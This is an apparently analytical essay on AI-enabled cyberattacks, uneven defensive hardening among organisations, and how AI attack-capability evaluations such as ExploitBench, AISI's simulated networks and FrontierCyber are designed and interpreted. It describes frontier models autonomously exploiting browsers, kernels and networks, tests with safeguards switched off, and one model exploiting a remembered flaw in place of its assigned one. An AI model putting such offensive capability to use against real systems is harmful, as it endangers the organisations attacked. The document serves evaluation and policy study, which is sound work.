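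AI also weakens the other limits on attackers. People without training can attack if a model supplies the skill. Investigators often recognise a group by its reused tools, working hours and file names, and a model leaves fewer such traces. Exploits appear sooner after a vulnerability is disclosed, which is why Murphy and Stone want trailing-edge firms to aim beyond current best practice.

One objection is that attackers hold back on purpose, because a very damaging attack provokes governments. The reply is that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers cannot foresee how much damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, said it had not meant to cause shortages.

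The calculation may still overstate how attractive small victims are. Criminals have to negotiate ransoms and move money after a break-in, and AI does not remove all of that work. The first publicly reported espionage campaign run largely by AI, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It is weak evidence of whom criminals will choose, because spies choose targets for their secrets.

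This argument mainly concerns who gets attacked. Easier access to attack skills makes both banks and shops easier to attack, and the gap in hardness between them grows only if banks respond more. Murphy and Stone expect banks to do so, because trailing-edge firms tend to raise their security spending after an attack rather than before one. If attacks hit many of these firms in the same year, they would compete to hire the same few specialists.

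### A divide between systems

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, forecast a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion that are more vulnerable". It called this almost certain, which on the UK government's probability scale means roughly 95% or more. The NCSC explained its forecast briefly, saying there was only a remote chance, about 5% or less, that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027.

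The forecast compares systems and does not mention the size of their owners. In the press release announcing it, the NCSC warned of a "growing divide" between organisations. That is a different claim, because one organisation can own systems on both sides of the forecast's comparison. For example, a bank may have a phone app that its engineers update every week and a payments system behind it that nobody has risked restarting for a year.

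In the same assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. That may still hold for well-defended networks, but Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack within about a year of the assessment, so attack tools seem to have improved faster than the NCSC expected. Unless defensive AI has also spread faster than expected, the divide will have opened early.

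### Who gets the best models

Restricted access to the strongest models is the most visible reason defenders progress at different speeds. Anthropic reported that when it started Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. The requirements are sensible, since an intruder at a careless partner could misuse the model, but they favour organisations that are already well protected. OpenAI's Daybreak also promotes AI for defensive work such as code review and threat modelling.

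The roughly 200 organisations with early access are a tiny share of the world's total, but many of them make software that others use. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, a furniture shop that uses Firefox gets the fix with its next update. Early access therefore creates the largest differences in hardness in software that an organisation writes for itself.

The value of a restricted model also depends on what everyone else can get. In July 2026, UK and US government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' programs. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, compared with six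 or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have received less help. Even so, a defender with only Kimi K3 could have rehearsed a common kind of intrusion but probably not the hardest browser exploits, and attackers with only Kimi K3 had the same limitation. A defender who has not been granted restricted access is worst off when attackers get access to a closed model first, for instance by stealing it or buying it illegally.

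Under differential access, a 2025 policy proposal, developers would plan this distribution to favour defenders. They would promote wide use of low-risk abilities, check who uses the riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders. A defender's priority would depend on whether it can use the model well and keep it secure, and on how many others rely on the defender.

The proposal is especially meant to reach organisations that are important but immature, such as electricity and water companies. Many run control equipment that was designed decades ago and is often separated from outside networks, and they employ few people who understand AI. A powerful model would do little for them directly, so the proposal gives priority to the companies that supply and protect them, including equipment makers and monitoring firms.

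In the short term, it recommends simple uses of AI, such as listing every connected device and noticing unusual traffic. These address the careless settings that intruders often exploit. Colonial Pipeline's attackers, for example, got in through remote access that did not require a second proof of identity, so they needed no major software flaw.

In one version of the proposal, a government or developer keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences. A weak defender would learn about its vulnerabilities without having to protect the model from theft. It would still need someone to fix them, and a business such as a furniture shop, which has neither mature security nor a critical function, would be among the last to benefit.

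### Money, staff and nationality

The AI itself is often affordable. The AI Security Institute spent less than £1,000 on AI processing while searching its own cloud platform for weaknesses, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* welcomed the programme because advanced security had been "a luxury reserved for organizations with large budgets". However, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed. Replacing old equipment of that kind, such as a fifteen-year-old server, costs far more than searching for flaws, and model credits do not cover it.

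Skilled staff are probably harder to obtain than models or credits. Without skilled staff, a company that uses AI on its own code can build up the same kind of backlog that the open-source maintainers have.

How much work defenders must do to benefit from AI depends on which part of hardness it is meant to improve. Murphy and Stone point out that programmers use relatively few languages, so a tool that reviews code for one company will usually work for another. Every company's network is different, however, and someone has to connect a monitoring system to it and keep paying to run it. The gap between large and small organisations should therefore be smaller for flaws in common software than for detection. A firm with one IT employee gets a better browser without doing anything, but that employee may not have time to install a monitoring agent.

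An organisation's nationality can matter more than its size. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. During those weeks, a large bank in an allied country had no more access to them than a small shop did. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the country that produces a model can now withdraw access within days, even from allies. They accept that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions.

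### Protection that small organisations inherit

A small organisation can let someone else do much of its hardening. If the furniture shop moves to a hosted service, the provider's engineers patch the web server and monitor it overnight, as they do for thousands of other shops. Automatic updates similarly patch phones and browsers, and managed security providers monitor their customers' networks for a fee. Murphy and Stone accept that cloud suppliers can fix their software faster than customers who run it themselves, and they recommend replacing vulnerable in-house software with services from well-run suppliers.

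In the earlier example, the shop's software had twelve usable flaws a year, each open for 20 days, which gave a 48% chance that at least one was open at any moment. Suppose nine of those flaws are now in software that the provider patches within a day. The other three are in the shop's own add-ons, which still take 20 days to patch. The average number of open flaws falls to (9 × 1 + 3 × 20) ÷ 365, or 0.19, and the chance that at least one is open falls to 17%. The shop has become much harder to attack without hiring anyone. The three flaws in its add-ons now account for 87% of the remaining exposure.

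Inherited protection can arrive slowly when it has to pass through several suppliers. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers steal secrets from servers. Companies that ran ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but owners of firewalls and industrial controllers containing the same library had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Murphy and Stone report that these fixes took weeks, and never came where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

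Customers who share a supplier are exposed to the same supplier failures. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in a normal update to network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations received it. Customers who ignored the update were safer than those who followed the usual advice and installed it promptly.

The UK government hopes to provide shared protection nationally. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the NCSC and the science ministry are developing Cyber Shield, a blueprint for AI agents that work together to defend the country. Small organisations could gain the most, since they have the least protection of their own. Cyber Shield may take some time. David Chismon of the NCSC recently warned that ideas for autonomous AI defence were not yet mature enough to rely on.

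### What large organisations have to maintain

Murphy and Stone's main example of a trailing-edge organisation is Equifax, a credit agency that lost the records of about 148 million Americans in 2017. In March of that year, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US government alerted Equifax, which circulated the warning widely and patched its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice them.

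Equifax had a security chief, an IT department and regular audits before its breach. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's systems, but Equifax did not act on it in time. Two executives shared responsibility for operations and security, and their teams communicated poorly, a problem that more money would not necessarily have solved.

Complete patching is difficult for a large organisation, even a careful one. Suppose each machine has an independent 99% chance of being patched on time. A shop with 10 machines has about a 10% chance of missing at least one, while a company with 10,000 machines is practically certain to miss some and will miss 100 on average. To match the shop's 10%, the company would have to miss only about one machine in 100,000. It may not need to, because it can divide its network to prevent one forgotten machine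 from exposing the rest in the way that one forgotten application did at Equifax.

AI may help large organisations most with this problem. Murphy and Stone suggest that a system that reads logs and network traffic to list every device and program would probably have revealed the forgotten application. An organisation with 10 machines has much less use for such a system.

Operators of critical infrastructure, many of which are large, have further difficulties. According to Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, AI security researchers often assume that they can test offline and see how a model works, but operators in power, water and transport have to keep their systems running, have little time for testing, and combine old equipment with products they cannot inspect. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC forecast that by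 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such old technology at scale.

Other large organisations are among the best defended in the world. Google uses AI to search for flaws in its software before it reaches users, and some technology companies also look for zero-days in other firms' products. An average for large organisations would therefore describe neither Google nor Equifax well.

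### Who admits to leaving flaws unpatched

Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, reports on the October survey from Chainguard, a company that sells software security. In it, 66% of security leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue admitted leaving high or critical vulnerabilities unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with less than $250 million. Wakefield Research conducted the survey online in September 2026, questioning 1,300 people in ten countries at director level or above.

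Large companies may look worse only because they have more flaws to deal with. Suppose companies of every size are equally likely to put off any given serious flaw, and 73% of the smaller ones put off none in a year. A company with 3.4 times as many serious flaws would then have a 0.73^3.4, or 34%, chance of putting off none. That would produce the 66% that Chainguard found, even though the large company was just as careful with each flaw. A billion-dollar company could easily have more than 3.4 times as many serious flaws as a company a quarter of its size, in which case it might be more careful with each one.

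Smaller companies may also know less about their flaws, and a security leader can only admit to leaving a flaw unpatched if someone has found it. Suppose 66% of companies of any size would put off fixing a serious flaw they knew about. If every large company knows of at least one, but only 41% of smaller companies do, then 27% of the smaller ones will admit to it. A company that bought its first AI scanner could therefore truthfully change its answer from "no" to "yes" while its security improved.

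Chainguard sells an alternative to ordinary patching, so it benefits if companies believe that patching is failing. This is a reason to be cautious about its alarming overall figures, such as the 93% of respondents who worried that their companies could not deal with AI-driven exploits quickly enough. Its commercial interest explains less of the difference between large and small companies, since it can sell to both.

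The survey also covered only companies with at least 500 employees, or 250 in Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It therefore compares large companies with medium-sized ones, and a shop with five employees could be in a very different position. The survey is still good evidence that having a billion dollars in revenue does not ensure that a company patches promptly.

The reasons for delay differed by company size. Large companies most often mentioned disruption to operations (48%) and revenue-generating work that took priority (46%). The main problem for smaller companies was testing patches, which 59% found difficult. AI could plausibly make testing much easier, but it cannot make companies prioritise security over short-term sales. If those priorities are what hold the larger companies back, the smaller ones in the survey could improve faster.

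The survey also suggests that many of these companies lack time more than money. Poireault reports that 70% of respondents found it easy to secure a budget for defence against AI-driven threats, yet 39% had bought tools they had not deployed. Only 22% rated their tools very effective. About half had moved staff from other work to fixing vulnerabilities, and 40% had hired more security staff.

### Whether the gap is growing, and whether AI is the cause

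A single survey can show a gap between organisations, but to learn whether it is growing, researchers need to ask similar organisations the same question at different times. Murphy and Stone quote the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024*, which described the distance between the most and least resilient organisations as "widening at an alarming rate". This supports the claim that the gap is growing, but the report dates from before AI could find flaws in large numbers or carry out long attacks, so the growth it describes must have come mostly from other causes.

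The UK government's annual survey of businesses can be used to track the share of small and large firms that have a policy of patching within two weeks. However, firms may write such a policy to satisfy a customer without changing what they do. Insurance claims record actual losses, but they depend on whom attackers choose as well as on how hard the targets are. If cheap attacks lead criminals to target small firms, those firms will make more claims even if their defences have improved.

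The choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose a large firm cuts its patching time from 30 days to 15, and a small firm cuts its own from 60 to 40. The difference between them shrinks from 30 days to 25, but the small firm goes from taking twice as long as the large one to taking 2.7 times as long. Exposure windows also depend on how quickly exploits appear. For the two firms that patched in 7 and 45 days, faster exploits alone widened the difference between their windows from 15 days to 38. AI can therefore widen the gap in exposure by helping attackers, even if no defender uses it.

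Researchers could also try to measure how much AI has helped defenders by comparing the organisations admitted to Glasswing in April with those admitted in June. If the first group fixed serious flaws faster between April and June, and the second group caught up after joining, early access would be a likely cause. Simply comparing partners with other organisations would be misleading, because Anthropic selected partners that were important and had to be secure, and these might have improved anyway. Comparing the two groups of partners would remove much of this bias, but not all of it, since Anthropic presumably had reasons for choosing the first group first.

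Attacks have begun to change only recently. In early November, British officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Google had already counted more exploited flaws by August, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in disclosures. Three weeks after the officials' statement, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. If those attacks are widening the gap between large and small organisations, surveys from before the autumn would have missed most of the effect.

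### The attacks of autumn 2026

In most of these attacks, the attackers used tools that security testers had built for their own work and that let an AI model carry out an intrusion. They combined these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's judgement that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The attacks were fast, thorough and cheap, but they exploited familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

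This is strong evidence that organisations can defend themselves without the best AI. A small firm with a well-run hosting provider and two-factor authentication could have resisted most of these attacks, but a large institution that neglected such basics would have been vulnerable to them. Artex, the program attracting the most attention at the time, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission, a large organisation.

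The NCSC can only judge the attacks it knows about. These programs are easy to detect, so its sample may miss quieter attacks. It may also miss attacks on small firms that keep no records of their networks. A preventable attack can still be hard to prevent. Equifax could have prevented its breach by updating one application, but failed to do so in the months it had.

Good practice is also becoming more demanding. On 1 December, a week after its report on the autumn attacks, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. In 2025, only about a third of UK businesses had a policy of patching within two weeks.

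The new advice supports Murphy and Stone's warning that catching up with today's leaders will not be enough. It does not simply favour large organisations over small ones. The furniture shop can meet the new standard if its hosting provider does the patching, except for the add-ons the shop maintains itself. A billion-dollar company that needs longer than the standard allows just to convene the people who approve patches will not meet it, however much it spends on AI.

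## Measuring attack capability while the targets change

Suppose a tester keeps a copy of the furniture shop's server from early March 2026 and sets the newest AI model to attack it every six months. If the first model fails and a later one gets in, the later model may be better at hacking, but its training data may also have included descriptions of the photograph flaw, which became public on 20 March. The old server may also have become easier for everyone to attack, because people have since published tools and techniques that work on software of its age. If the tester instead updates the server before every test, a better model can score lower than its predecessor because the flaws the earlier model used are gone.

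Tests on old, known flaws are the easiest to repeat. Tests on real, current systems come closest to what an attacker faces, but those systems keep changing. Simulated networks are more realistic than isolated flaws and stay the same until someone rebuilds them.

### Known flaws

ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working exploits. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own commands. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

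Some of that score may come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned 2023 flaw, then recalled a different public flaw from 2024 and exploited that instead. An attacker facing such an old program could do the same, so the success is real, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would handle a flaw that nobody had written about.

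OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra exploited 39% of them and Sol 5.5%. Sol's figure is too low because the test cut it off after 300 turns. It reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full exploit, in which case no model could reach 100%.

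Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the older flaws and three to seven times as high on the newer ones, depending on which of Sol's figures one uses. The older test understated the difference because Astra had reached the maximum score. The newer test also gives no credit for partial progress and includes official Chrome releases, whereas the older one uses V8 outside a complete browser. So Astra's fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much it had relied on memory or how much harder Chrome had become.

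A test that models have nearly solved is called saturated. OpenAI has retired two saturated tests that it used to judge whether models had reached the High level. Results from an old test and its replacement can't be placed on one scale unless some models take both.

The research group Epoch AI built such a scale from about fifteen tests to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview was the leap that Anthropic had described. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploit development on known flaws, so remembering those flaws from training could have raised many of the scores. This probably doesn't explain much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, because the two models appeared in the same month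 and had similar opportunities to learn about the flaws.

Some observers had seen no difference between these two models. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that some of the tests were close to saturated.

Scores also depend on which protections the testers leave on. ExploitBench keeps V8's standard protections on, but ExploitGym, a larger collection of known flaws, switches standard protections off, according to Epoch AI. ExploitGym estimates that 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit even with them off. If that also holds for the updated version OpenAI used, Astra's score of 42.4% was about two-thirds of the achievable maximum.

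### Counting newly found flaws

Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws organisations had reported. Across 21 organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits for Glasswing partners probably also led them to search more, so they might have found many of the same flaws with an older model.

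Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Epoch AI thought the main gains in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Severity judgement still has plenty of room for improvement, since maintainers later gave lower ratings to many flaws that Claude had rated as serious.

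Only one of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl was a vulnerability. This result is especially hard to interpret because outside experts had examined curl for years and its developers had already used several AI scanners. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

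But a much better model would also find almost nothing if the earlier tools had left few flaws in curl. To tell whether Mythos Preview was better, testers could give it and an older model a version of curl from before the AI scans. If Mythos Preview found 30 flaws there and the older model found 10, its single finding in the current version would reflect how hard curl had become, not a lack of progress in AI.

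### Simulated networks

Nobody patches a simulated network between tests, so changes in the target cannot explain a rise in the score. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks from the AI Security Institute (AISI). One is the company network where Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance kept rising by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the computing a model could use, so a comparison is fair only if the models have the same computing budget.

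Even a model's name is not precise enough to identify what was tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, also called Mythos Preview, finished the same company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the same Cooling Tower network in 3 of 10.

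AISI also runs shorter tests of individual skills, limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI knows that this limit understates what models can do, but without it the best models succeed too often for the tests to distinguish between them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long experts would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could not measure by how much, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit.

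In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) cautioned that its test networks lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this was still true in July. Without these defences, every model looks more dangerous than it would be on a guarded network.

They may also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra did better than Sol at attacking simulated networks and exploiting flaws, but its success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, against Sol's 51%. A new model that is better at breaking in but no better at hiding will improve a lot on a network with no defenders, but less on a monitored one.

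AISI has since built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

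All three models faced the same network, so the difference between them is good evidence of rapid progress. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zero Energy went from unsolved to saturated within one generation of models, so success rates on it can no longer distinguish the strongest models, though time and cost might.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes the Zero Energy range as hardened. Security controls make a network harder to enter, but a model may do much worse if defenders also change passwords or disconnect machines during the attack. Measuring that effect requires testing the same attacker against different defences, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did.

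### Real systems at a stated date

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* presents a test that uses real phones, databases, browsers and other software. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model how to attack. To make the results repeatable, Irregular fixes everything except the model's route to the objective. Each challenge has an environment (the system under attack), an objective, and a configuration (the model's starting access, tools, information and budget).

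For example, a model might control an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and have to get a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular hides a marker that the model can read only if it reaches the objective, so retrieving the marker proves that the model succeeded, even if it took a route Irregular hadn't thought of.

When a challenge leaves the attack route open, its difficulty is hard to know in advance. Before any model runs, Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how closely experts have already examined the code, how strong its protections are and how many steps an attack will probably need. It sorts the challenges into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the run, it checks the predictions against what the models did, including partial progress. To detect partial progress on one phone, for example, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive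 name. If a model that is supposed to see only the browser mentions that name, it has probably obtained information the browser should have blocked, even if it never reaches the objective.

Irregular's predictions need this correction because they evidently did not separate Medium challenges from Hard ones very well for Astra or Sol. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Sol's rates were nearly the same in all three bands, at 14%, 15% and 17%. The total across many challenges is therefore more reliable than the difficulty label on any one of them.

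Real systems also become harder to attack as their makers patch flaws, and easier as other people publish new techniques. Irregular deals with this by using snapshots, which specify the exact targets, versions and settings used in an evaluation at a stated time. It also records the objectives and scoring rules. A snapshot may contain the latest version of a program or an older one with a known flaw. Irregular labels the two kinds of challenge differently, because finding a new flaw and exploiting a known one are different abilities.

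Irregular does not consider a June run of one model comparable with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot of the programs, because public knowledge about those programs has changed. Suppose that in June a challenge contains a flaw nobody knows about. In July a researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and several security companies explain how the flaw works. The June model had to discover the flaw, while a September model might look it up online or remember it from recent training. If the September model solves ten more challenges, we can't tell from the total how many it solved because of what people published in July.

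Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time, as it did with Astra and Sol. This is a good rule, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If one model's training data ends six months later than the other's, that data may contain more about the targets, even when both models are tested on the same day. A model with no internet access and no training after June has no more information about the targets in September than it had in June. Testers should therefore report each model's knowledge cutoff as well as the test date.

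### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, and two days later it began releasing the model. Its most direct evidence came from tests in which its own experts watched Astra attack a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research.

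Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and it could direct up to 64 subagents (other AI agents that work on parts of the task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system in no more than 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

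In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | One browser and one operating-system kernel | 226 challenges on many kinds of software and devices |
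| Information | Source code and web access | Depends on the challenge, with no public internet |
| Protections | Official browser release; operating system in a "hardened configuration" | Depend on the challenge; in one browser challenge, the sandbox was off |
| Result | Both attacks succeeded | 86 solved, including none of seven Elite challenges |

Both reports can be accurate. OpenAI keeps the names of the products it tested secret, so outsiders cannot check whether Irregular tested the same ones. Even if it did, the objectives may have differed. Astra began its attack on the operating system with an account on the machine, whereas some FrontierCyber challenges begin with only a text message to a phone. Web access may also have helped Astra in OpenAI's tests, for example by letting it read about earlier research on similar software.

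The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Neither OpenAI's framework nor the cybersecurity section of its system card defines the word, and Irregular's report on Astra does not define "fully hardened". The system card applies "hardened" both to the official browser release and to the V8 engine in ExploitBench, although OpenAI notes that the engine is not a full browser. The word could plausibly mean that every protection an ordinary user would have is switched on. By that definition, the browser attacked in Irregular's report was not hardened, because the sandbox was off. The target of OpenAI's first successful browser attack was not hardened either, but the target of the second, the stable release, probably was.

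OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures. A working attack on the official version of a browser proves that the model can succeed at least once, while a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the budget, tools and number of attempts it had. Seven Elite challenges are also a small sample. If Astra had an independent 30% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 8% of the time.

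However, the Critical threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has published detailed results for only two. Irregular's zero-days cover more targets, but none that it considers fully hardened. The published evidence therefore supports the rating as a sensible precaution but doesn't show that every part of the definition is met. Zero Energy has since strengthened the case under the threshold's other condition, carrying out complete attacks from a general goal, but it is only a simulation.

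The expert-led tests also don't show how much had changed since the previous model, Sol, because OpenAI reports no attempt by Sol on the same browser and operating system. Sol might have deserved the Critical rating too if it had succeeded in 400 hours where Astra took 41, whereas a complete failure would have given OpenAI much better grounds for rating only Astra Critical.

### Testing two models on two versions

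Testers can separate progress in AI from changes in the targets by running an old and a new model against old and new versions of the same products. Suppose they choose 100 objectives that make sense on both versions, such as reading a protected file on a server. They do all four sets of runs in the same month, with the same tools, starting access and budget. The invented results below show the number of objectives each model reaches.

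| | 2025 versions | 2027 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 40 | 20 |
| 2027 model | 70 | 45 |

A tester who always used the latest model and current targets would have seen the score rise from 40 to 45, and might have thought that attack ability had barely changed. One who kept the 2025 targets would have seen it rise from 40 to 70, and might have thought that real systems were now far more vulnerable. With all four results, testers can see that the new model is much better, by 30 objectives on the 2025 targets and 25 on the current ones. They can also see that the targets have become much harder, by 20 objectives for the old model and 25 for the new one. The first tester saw a rise of only 5 because the harder targets offset 25 of the new model's 30-objective gain.

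Chance could easily explain a difference of five objectives out of 100, but not a difference of 30. Testers should therefore be cautious about small differences, such as whether the targets became harder by 20 objectives or by 25.

The pattern can also show what kind of hardening took place. If the old model fell from 40 to 5 on the new versions while the new model fell only from 70 to 65, then defenders closed most of the routes the old model could find and few of the others. This could happen if they used the old model to search for flaws.

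Publicised flaws still complicate the results, because the 2027 model's training data may describe flaws in the 2025 versions. The testers can check the records of each run for the use of such flaws. If 15 of the model's 70 successes used a flaw that became public after 2025 and before its training ended, its real improvement on the old versions lies between 15 and 30 objectives, because it might have achieved some or all of those 15 another way. General techniques learned from recent publications should still count as ability, since they will also help the model against new targets.

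OpenAI's two versions of ExploitBench come closest to this design, since Astra and Sol were tested on both. But the versions contain different flaws and use different scoring, so the results cannot show whether Chrome became harder to attack. FrontierCyber could support a proper comparison more easily because it already uses both current and older versions of software.

Keeping old models and targets available for the test takes some planning. As AISI points out, a developer may withdraw a closed model but cannot take back an open-weight model that testers have already downloaded. An open-weight model would therefore make a good reference attacker for many years, even though AISI found that the best ones were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. Testers can store old programs and phones, but only the provider can keep an old version of a cloud service running.

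Testers can save the monitoring software and an AI defender from 2025, then test them and their 2027 equivalents against the same attackers. They can't preserve the 2025 security staff, so this comparison would cover the automated part of detection but leave out much of what people add.

The testers should also record the time and money that attacks take, because both are part of what makes a target hard. By Irregular's estimate, Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's at the same price per token, a gain that success rates alone would not show. Costs remain useful even when a model reaches every objective. If the 2027 model scored 100 on both versions but spent $50 per success on the old one and $400 on the new one, the targets would have become eight times as expensive for it to attack.

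## What uneven hardening does to a threshold, and how thresholds could be revised

Matched tests can show how much models have improved and how much their targets have hardened. Whether the developer should then move its threshold depends on which targets hardened, because average hardness can rise while a new model becomes able to break into most organisations.

### A thousand organisations

Suppose one scale measures both a model's hacking ability and an organisation's hardness, and a model can break into any organisation whose hardness is no higher than the model's ability. Of 1,000 organisations, 100 leaders have a hardness of 8, 400 in the middle have 5, and 500 weak ones have 3. The best model has an ability of 4, so it can break into the 500 weak ones. Its developer sets a threshold at 8, the hardness of the leaders.

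A few years later, the best model has reached 8. The table shows two ways the targets might have changed by then, and compares the threshold fixed at 8 with one that always equals the leaders' current hardness.

| Situation | Hardness (leaders, middle, weak) | Best model | Organisations it can break into | Threshold fixed at 8 | Threshold that follows the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8, 5, 3 | 4 | 500 | Not reached | Not reached |
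| Weak organisations stay the same | 10, 6, 3 | 8 | 900 | Reached | Not reached |
| Every group hardens by 5 | 13, 10, 8 | 8 | 500 | Reached | Not reached |

If the weak organisations stay at 3, the new model can break into 900 organisations, although average hardness has risen from 4.3 to 4.9. The fixed threshold triggers a warning but the moving one doesn't, because the leaders have moved to 10. A moving baseline can therefore miss a rising risk when the leaders pull ahead. If every group instead hardens by 5, the new model can break into only 500 organisations, as many as its much weaker predecessor could at the start. It still reaches the fixed threshold, so a fixed baseline can overstate a change in risk when everyone hardens.

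The model reaches the fixed threshold in both outcomes and doesn't reach the moving threshold in either, so neither threshold distinguishes between them. Average hardness has a similar problem, because it rises even when only the leaders improve. If they had reached 40 instead of 10, the average would be 7.9, but the model could still break into the same 900 organisations.

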